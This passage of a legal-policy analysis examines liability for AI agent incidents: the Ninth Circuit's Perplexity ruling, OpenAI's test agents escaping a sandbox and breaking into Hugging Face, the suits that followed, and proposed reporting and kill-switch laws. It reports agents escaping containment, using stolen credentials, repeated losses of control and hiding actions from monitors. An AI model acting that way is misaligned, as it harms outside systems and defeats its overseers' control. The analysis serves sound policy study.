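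### Why the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction

The Ninth Circuit suspended Chesney's order during the appeal and vacated it on August 4. Writing for the panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) concluded that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, so the panel did not need to decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed its customers' permission.

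The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, which the judges read to mean a person or an organization. Since the Assistant is neither, they asked whether Perplexity had used it as a tool to enter Amazon's computers. They concluded that the user had entered them, with the Assistant's help. The user's browser requested every page from Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but the judges did not consider that alone to be entry.

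*Power Ventures* did not settle the question of access. The 2016 opinion was mostly about authorization, and the court assumed without discussion that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. A ruling can therefore seem to answer a question the judges never examined, and Chesney's short order applied this one as though they had examined access.

The panel also relied on the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule applies in civil suits under the CFAA too. Amazon's reading might have made its own customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity, and the judges doubted that Congress wanted that.

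Amazon's claim under the California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly and also covers anyone who causes access, but the panel still thought the user was the one responsible.

The court limited its decision. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. The panel left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controls the Assistant enough to count as entering Amazon's computers. It did not consider whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and it said that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. This is close to Schauer's recommendation that courts decide a first case narrowly and postpone the general rule. The panel sent the case back to the trial court, where Amazon can try to show that Perplexity has more control than the first record suggested.

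### Praise and doubts

Civil liberties groups welcomed the result. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" and thought the appeals court had replaced a bad precedent with a better one.

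In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman was less sure. He expects courts to examine exactly what each company does to help its users, and to hold it responsible once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line." That could produce inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits. He also asked where the decision leaves users, since Amazon may have claims against its own customers if they are the ones who access the site.

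A tool can have more than one user, so calling the Assistant a tool does not resolve the main dispute. When a customer asks for paper towels, the customer chooses the goal and Perplexity's servers help choose the steps. The panel gave more weight to the customer's request and the browser's location than to control over the steps, but it said little about why.

The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers that the way they build an agent may now decide a lawsuit over it. An agent that works through the customer's browser carries less legal risk for its developer than one that contacts a website from the developer's own servers. This distinction is easy to apply, but a website owner who wants to keep agents out may see little difference between the two designs. It also gives companies a reason to have agents contact websites from the customer's computer, whether or not that makes the agents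 safer.

### When the developer is also the user

In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built the agents, gave them their task and ran them on its own systems, with no customer using them. If an agent is a tool and the person who uses it is the one who accesses a computer, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the party that accessed Hugging Face's systems. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to companies as well as people.

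However, the Assistant went to the store its user had named, whereas OpenAI told its agents to attack a test target and they chose Hugging Face themselves. The table applies the court's reasoning to four situations, only the first of which the court has considered.

| Situation | Who probably accesses the computer | Is the access intentional? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer sends an agent to a store through the customer's own browser | The customer | Yes |
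| A customer sends an agent that runs on the developer's servers | Unclear | Yes, for whoever the court decides accessed the store |
| A developer tells its agent to break into another company | The developer | Yes |
| A developer tells its agent to attack a test target, and the agent breaks into another company | The developer | Doubtful |

In the last situation, describing the agents as tools can both help and hurt a prosecutor. It prevents OpenAI from treating them as independent offenders. But the clearest evidence of a decision to enter Hugging Face is in the agents' written reasoning, and a court can't attribute a tool's intent to the company because a tool legally has none. If employees had written those messages, a court could have attributed their intent to the company, because companies are generally responsible for crimes their employees commit on the job.

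Perplexity argued in its own case that software has no intent apart from what its user directs it to do. That argument would help OpenAI here, because OpenAI directed its agents to break into a computer that it was allowed to attack.

### Whether OpenAI committed a federal crime

The appeals court in *Morris* held that prosecutors did not have to prove intent to cause damage, but they did have to prove that Morris meant to enter other people's computers. Congress has since rewritten the damage offenses, but the ones that cover unintended damage still require proof that the defendant meant to enter the computer.

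A prosecutor would probably start with the felony of intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage. A jury could find OpenAI reckless because it ran hacking tests with some safeguards off, let the tests continue after a security alert, and resumed them after the agents caused an outage.

Recklessness, however, is enough only for the damage. The entry itself must be intentional, and carelessly containing an AI agent does not meet that requirement. The misdemeanor of causing damage and loss, which does not require recklessness, also requires intentional entry, as does the separate offense of obtaining information from a computer. The act's only damage offense that does not require access covers sending a harmful program or command, but the sender must intend the damage.

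The 1994 version of the offense, which covered reckless senders who never accessed the computer themselves, might have fit somewhat better, but prosecutors would still have had to show that someone at OpenAI knowingly caused the transmission.

Prosecutors could reply that Morris did not choose his victims individually either. His worm found the computers, and the court still held that he intended to enter them. But Morris wanted his program to spread to other people's computers, while OpenAI's staff, as far as anyone has shown, wanted the agents to stay in the test.

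Evidence about what employees knew could change this analysis. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet, which is not the same as breaking into a computer. If someone at OpenAI realized that the agents were entering other people's systems and let them continue, the access would look much more deliberate. Some federal courts have let juries combine what several employees knew, but partial knowledge in several departments does not easily establish a purpose that no employee had.

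The rule of lenity would favor OpenAI on any real ambiguity about intent, but the Ninth Circuit's other concerns would not help the company. The court worried about criminalizing ordinary online shopping, but breaking into a company's servers with stolen credentials is what Congress wrote the law to prevent.

On the public evidence, the government could probably show that the access was unauthorized and that OpenAI was responsible for the agents, but it would have trouble proving intent. No federal charge over the intrusion has become public, which may be because of that difficulty or because Hugging Face believes OpenAI meant no harm.

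### The LASST suit

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the same California computer crime law that Amazon used against Perplexity. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes LASST's claims that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them, took data, and introduced a "computer contaminant." The Ninth Circuit's reading of that law does not bind the state court, though the judge may find it persuasive.

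The complaint also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm." A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia had already rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

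Air Canada lost because it had been careless about the information its website gave a customer. LASST's claim is harder to prove, since the California computer crime law requires a *knowing* violation. Even if OpenAI cannot blame its agents, that does not prove anyone at the company knew what the agents were doing.

LASST also has to show an injury of its own, because it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs seek court orders against unlawful business practices. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to explain the intrusion to regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory from a doctors' association in 2023, but federal courts are more skeptical of groups whose claimed injury is the time or money they chose to spend responding to a problem. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because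 Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not.

LASST seeks no damages, only its legal fees and an order forbidding OpenAI from *knowingly* accessing computers without authorization, whether directly or through agents. Such an order would add little to existing law. It would not specify how OpenAI must build or monitor a sandbox, much as the FTC's order against LabMD named no specific safeguard. It also might not cover another escape that nobody noticed. OpenAI called the intrusion serious but the suit "completely without merit."

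On November 12, LASST's lawyers and others brought a broader case for four nonprofits. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It alleges that AI agents also tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and "must be stopped." The complaint attributes the intrusion to how the whole industry works, whereas LASST's first suit treats it as a computer crime by one company.

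### California's suit

Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion. The BBC reported that this seemed to be the first such suit by a state, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the event on a failure of management and repeatedly describes the attack as OpenAI's own. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

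The state makes several allegations that no court has yet tested:

- OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, but did not follow its own policies.
- In the weeks before the intrusion, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.
- It told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.
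- It answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. How much the gap matters depends on what counts as losing control, which could range from an agent ignoring an instruction to another break-in.

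California alleges unlawful and misleading business practices under the Unfair Competition Law. It also alleges a *public nuisance*, meaning interference with a right that a community shares. The state wants orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, along with restitution, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants.

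The penalties depend mainly on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one misleading statement to each of a million customers, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state's deception claims could therefore lead to far larger penalties than its claims about the escapes.

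OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. The same problem at other laboratories may justify a general rule, but it does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

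Plaintiffs have already used the published reports against OpenAI. Much of LASST's account of the intrusion comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's review. This gives other companies a reason to publish less, unless courts and regulators also penalize them for withholding information. California attempts to do that in its complaint by treating the alleged lack of cooperation as part of the wrongdoing.

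### The norm each legal theory would set

The same intrusion could leave quite different rules behind, depending on which theory succeeds.

| Legal theory | What the court would mainly ask | What companies would have reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | Did the company knowingly enter someone else's computer or cause the entry? | Stop a test once staff know that an agent is breaking into outside systems |
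| Unfair competition | Did it break another law, treat people unfairly or mislead them? | Make only safety promises that they keep |
| Public nuisance | Does its conduct endanger a right that the public shares? | Convince a judge that future tests will be safe |
| Negligence | Did a lack of reasonable care cause an injury that the law compensates? | Match the precautions of careful competitors |
| Product liability | Did a defective product hurt someone? | Design and label products more safely before release |

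Intrusion law could discourage monitoring, because a company that watches its agents closely is more likely to know when they break in. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, but ordinary inattention usually doesn't.

A deception case has the same weakness as the FTC's first data security cases, which the FTC could not bring against a company that had promised nothing. If California wins mainly on what OpenAI told the public, other developers may respond by saying less about safety. A ruling that the testing itself was unfair would let regulators also act against developers that had promised nothing, as the FTC's case against BJ's did in data security.

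Public nuisance law lets a state sue before anyone is seriously injured, which suits a danger that officials expect to grow. It also gives a judge broad power to decide what the company must do. Courts disagree about how widely it applies. A California appeals court used it in 2017 to make paint companies pay to remove lead paint they had promoted decades earlier, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to a company's marketing of opioids. If the known victim of an AI agent's escape is a single company, a judge would have to decide which public right the escape endangers.

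Negligence fits Bonta's account of the intrusion best, because negligence cases usually concern foreseeable harm and missing precautions. But his suit does not seek damages for negligence, and Hugging Face, the company best placed to seek them, has not sued. If its losses were mostly staff time and investigation costs, Hugging Face would also have to overcome the economic loss rule, which California's highest court used in 2019 to reject negligence claims by businesses that lost customers because of a huge gas leak. If a negligence case reached a jury, the precautions that Anthropic and OpenAI published in August could become the standard for judging later escapes.

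Product liability law fits chatbots better than it fits internal tests. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June, includes two product liability counts and claims of negligence, deception and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not a product anyone had bought. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* nevertheless says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which makes a failed test sound like a defective product. A norm based on that description would encourage companies to be careful about what they release but would do less about dangerous models they keep for their own use.

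The parties may settle before a judge chooses among these theories, as Uber and Elaine Herzberg's family did. Other developers would then have only the settlement terms to study, as privacy lawyers study the FTC's orders.

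## Proposals for handling early agent incidents, tested against the record

No court has yet ruled in the suits over the Hugging Face intrusion, but legislators and scholars are already proposing rules for the next incident. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change at first, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose errors they could notice early and reverse easily.

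### Acting early or waiting

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that lawmakers should mostly wait. In his account, people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, and the resulting rules tend to protect large companies and go out of date. For example, after Mississippi required social media sites to verify users' ages, Bluesky, a small competitor of the big platforms, stopped operating there. He thinks that the general law of negligence, fraud and contract can deal with AI, and that legal change should be "rare, modest, and general."

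The history of the CFAA, one of Dickinson's case studies, partly supports him, because courts took so long to undo broad readings of the law. But Congress wrote a special law partly because general law handled intrusion badly, as *Lund* showed. General law also develops only when somebody sues and the case reaches a ruling. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, and Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI.

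In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), the law professor Roberta Romano argued that legislators in a crisis act quickly on poor information, and that the American political system then makes their mistakes hard to repeal. As a compromise, she proposed that financial laws passed after a crisis carry a sunset clause, so that they expire after a set number of years unless Congress reviews and renews them. John Coffee, another law professor, objected that the review would favor the industry, which would still be paying attention after the public had stopped.

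A sunset clause would have forced Congress to vote again on the CFAA, but the vote might not have improved the act, since Congress amended it repeatedly without defining "authorization." Sunset clauses seem better suited to emergency powers than to reporting duties, because reports supply the evidence a later review would need.

The case for acting early is that people are harmed while lawmakers wait. In Britain, thousands of people died on the roads before Parliament required a driving test. Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), a California Democrat, made a similar argument about AI in an August interview posted on his website. He said Congress should act this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies.

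### Reporting near misses and failed tests

Several bills would require developers to report dangerous model behavior to the government before it causes a disaster. The broadest is Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). A developer would have seven days to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorized access to systems. It would also have to report *near misses*, meaning serious harms that were likely and that only luck or an outsider prevented. The Commerce Department could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it failed to comply.

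The bill partly exempts testing. A developer need not report behavior that appeared solely because of an evaluation designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production and the behavior does not suggest how it would act in production. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but not an escape from the sandbox, so the exemption might not have applied. In that case, the bill could have required OpenAI to file a report within a week of the day one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet. The report would have been due in early June, more than a month before the break-in.

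Experience with breach notification supports sending these reports to a regulator, since Kesari found that requiring notice to regulators reduced identity theft more than the basic duty to notify consumers did. People learn to ignore frequent breach notices about minor events, but that risk is probably smaller with a specialized agency. A small staff could have read every report even if OpenAI had filed one for each of the 80 or so losses of control that California alleges.

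A bigger weakness is that a company only has to report what it knows or reasonably believes. Anthropic, for example, learned of Claude's break-ins only when it searched its test records months later. A reporting law would therefore work better if it also required such searches.

Unlike breach notification laws, which require notice to victims, Moran's bill also does not require the developer to tell the organization whose systems its agent entered. The information is exempt from public records laws, and the bill creates no way to pass a warning on to other developers.

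The *FRONTIER Act*, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would send incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, employees could submit reports too, but the bill drops the whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft. Employees could therefore be fired for reporting a danger. The Cruise case suggests why employee reports matter, since the company's own first reports left out the most damaging fact.

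The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the Under Secretary could raise that threshold, but the bill gives no power to lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover them until Congress amended it, a form of lock-in the bill could avoid by letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold too.

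As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new incident reporting duties. Many of the better features of breach notification laws came from states that changed California's version, so a federal ban could stop similar experiments. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Trahan proposed in November to keep more protective state laws but had not yet published new bill text.

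### Outside investigators and a response team

A report from the developer gives only the developer's account. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled on the NTSB, to investigate failures independently. Unlike METR, such a board would not need the developer's permission to investigate.

The Uber investigation is the best evidence for this idea. Prosecutors charged only the operator, while the NTSB also documented the company's failings. The NTSB's weakness is that nobody has to follow its advice. Tesla's recall came six years after the board criticized how the company's cars monitored drivers.

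An investigation board also needs protection from the government that creates it. The United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major computer intrusions, but the board could not compel companies to provide evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. Congress could reduce both problems by giving a new board subpoena power and its members fixed terms.

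Investigations take months, which is too slow for a victim who needs help within hours. A standing response team, like those the Foundation for American Innovation wants, could have helped Hugging Face by arranging in advance for victims to use AI models that do not refuse to analyze an attack. It could also have sent the intruder's traces to every major developer and asked whether the agents were theirs, which might have helped OpenAI discover its role sooner.

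CERT's history suggests that a government can create a response team quickly, but that competitors may take much longer to trust it. DARPA set up CERT within weeks, yet response teams were still working out how to share information more than a decade later. Fewer companies build advanced AI than run computer networks, which should make contacts between them easier to arrange. But AI companies compete intensely, and plaintiffs now suing them could use what they share.

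### Liability without fault and easier proof of negligence

Other proposals would make developers pay more often. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Duke law professor Keith Porcaro argues that courts should treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite. The law calls such work *ultrahazardous* because it is seriously dangerous even when everyone is careful, and whoever does it must pay for the harm regardless of precautions. Porcaro argues that this rule would spare judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a fast-changing field. The company hosting a model and the customer using it might each be liable for the full loss.

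An online essay, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further. It proposes that both criminal and civil law treat whatever an AI does as an act of the company that deployed it, and determine intent by what the AI itself intended. OpenAI would then be guilty if its agents intended to enter Hugging Face, even if no employee intended it. One reader replied that a dog's owner should pay for a bite, but that the law shouldn't treat the owner as having bitten someone. The objection is persuasive against criminal punishment, which normally requires a guilty mind, but it does not apply to compensation.

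The Uber case supports civil liability without fault. Many people made the decisions that put Herzberg in danger, and under such a rule no one would have had to sort out which of them was careless. But the rule would not have helped the plaintiffs in the data breach suits *Pisciotta* and *Krottner*, whose claims failed because the law did not compensate their kind of loss. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved the ultrahazardous category for risks of injury and property damage. An agent that reads a few files would usually cause neither, so it would fall outside the category unless courts or legislatures extended it.

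A more modest proposal would keep negligence but change what a victim must prove. Negligence law generally covers only foreseeable harm, and a developer might argue that nobody could have predicted an agent's exact mistake. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that controls household devices and turns on a stove at night, burning someone. Abungu thinks courts should ask whether injury from a malfunctioning agent was foreseeable in general, not whether anyone foresaw this malfunction.

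Abungu would apply this broad question when a court decides whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care. The victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury. He justifies the change by arguing that developers choose to build systems they cannot fully explain or predict. His argument is more convincing when applied to the freedom a developer gives an agent than to the difficulty of explaining a model, because developers may have no equally capable model that is easier to understand.

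Regulators and courts have sometimes reasoned this way already, as when NHTSA later found "foreseeable misuse" in Teslas and when the *Wyndham* court ruled on repeated break-ins. The Hugging Face intrusion may have a similar effect on AI developers without any change in the law. After so much publicity, a developer will struggle to convince a judge that it could not foresee an agent escaping from a hacking test. But Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help a company whose servers an agent entered.

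### The power to shut a system down

Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the intrusion. But the text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, before the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in. The intrusion drew more attention to an existing proposal, as the payroll breach did for breach notification in California.

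The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system they offer to others, if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. They would have to be able to stop the system, and to report a *covered incident* to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. These incidents include:

- unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
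- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

After such an incident, the department could order the company to restrict or shut down the system. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day.

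The bill exempts "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies to systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," and that argument would not bring an unreleased model under the law.

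Past suspensions offer some support for a shutdown power. Arizona suspended Uber and California suspended Cruise within weeks of their crashes. But both states acted after someone was hurt, and officials can use a shutdown power only once they know of the danger. Arizona also left its testing rules unchanged, so the suspension restrained Uber while other companies learned little about what the state expected.

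Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a power to shut down AI, what it would turn off, or when. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to companies. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill without a formal vote, but Senator Rand Paul objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul worried that the requirement might cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the issue first. Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay.

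Other bills have also stalled. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks after that report, the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

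Lieu still wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

### One small intrusion under three rules

Suppose a company is testing an unreleased agent. The agent exploits a flaw in its sandbox, enters the servers of a small hosting firm, reads a few files and leaves. A month later, an engineer notices the intrusion in the test records. The hosting firm has noticed nothing, and checking and repairing its servers would cost it $50,000.

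If the law requires a report only after a death or a catastrophe, the company can repair its sandbox and say nothing. The hosting firm does not know to check its servers, and other developers may keep using sandbox software with the same flaw. The next company learns it has little to gain from searching its records. The rule's advantage is that regulators receive few reports and can take each one seriously.

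If the law requires a company to tell the regulator about any unauthorized access, and the report can be used to fine or sue the company, its lawyers will probably take over the investigation and limit what the engineers write down, as they do after data breaches. They may also dispute whether the agent gained "access" at all, as in earlier intrusion cases. Other companies will learn that they have to report what they find, but also that it may be safer not to investigate.

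A third rule would require the same report but waive the fine for companies that disclose promptly. The company would still have to warn the hosting firm and pay the $50,000. This rule would teach the next company to search its records and report early, but the company may also learn that a careless test costs little if it reports promptly.

The table shows how existing and proposed laws would probably treat the example.

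| Law or bill | Report required? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | No, because nobody was hurt and the agent was in a safety test | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not, because the model was unreleased and in a test | In a House committee in late November |
| FRONTIER Act | Possibly, as a "loss of control," which the bill's definitions do not explain | Sent to two House committees in July |
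| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, unless the test was designed to elicit such a break-in | Draft dated June 23, 2026 |

LegiScan lists the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as referred to committee. According to BillTrack50, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, but only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, so a small intrusion would not qualify unless it suggested that a catastrophe was imminent.

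### Punishing companies and learning from them

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful but can also give it a reason to hide what went wrong. Immunity has the opposite effects. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can avoid much of this conflict by charging a lower fine to companies that report themselves.

Suppose the fine for an intrusion is $10 million, and outsiders discover one in five of the intrusions that companies keep secret. A company that stays silent pays $2 million per intrusion on average. If the fine for a company that reports promptly is $1.9 million, reporting is cheaper. The regulator then hears about every intrusion the company knows of, not just one in five. The company also has almost as much reason to prevent intrusions as before, because each one still costs it $1.9 million in fines, whereas full immunity would reduce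 that to zero.

Suppose lawsuits and lost customers cost the company another $3 million whenever an intrusion becomes public. Staying silent then costs $2.6 million on average (20% of $13 million), while disclosure costs $3 million even if the regulator waives the fine, so the company does better to say nothing. Raising the fine for a concealed intrusion to $20 million makes disclosure the better choice, because the average cost of silence rises to $4.6 million (20% of $23 million). The regulator could even fine companies that report themselves, by up to $1.6 million, without making silence cheaper.

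The reduced fine also gives companies no reason to check their records. If the law punishes only companies that knew about an intrusion and hid it, a company can avoid punishment by not looking. One commenter on the no-fault essay argued that negligence law creates a similar problem, because a company may prefer not to gather evidence that its model is risky if that evidence can help prove it was careless. Liability without fault avoids this problem, since the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk.

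Moran's bill instead limits how others can use a report. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in court, but a victim could still win with other evidence. The company's original test records would probably remain available, because the bill protects only material created solely for the report. This protection might make companies more willing to write down what happened, but it would also give them a reason to claim that every useful document was part of the report.

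Moran's bill goes too far in barring governments from using the information "to regulate" the developer, except to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting law itself. An agency that learned from a report that a company's sandboxes were unsafe might have to argue about whether requiring better ones counted as responding to a danger. The Kill Switch Act is more cautious. When setting a fine, the department must consider whether a company voluntarily disclosed a violation, but the act promises no particular reduction.

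Aviation offers a narrower form of immunity. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report safety problems to a program run by NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, even if the aviation regulator learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI developers could protect a company that discovers and reports an unexpected escape by its agents, but not a company that saw its agents escaping and let the test continue.

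The comparison is imperfect because a pilot's own life is at risk in a crash, while an AI company usually puts other people's systems at risk. Any immunity should therefore apply to government fines and not to the victim's losses. In the example, the company would avoid a fine by reporting promptly but would still owe the hosting firm $50,000. Because of the economic loss rule, that payment might not be required under existing law, so Congress would have to create that duty as well.
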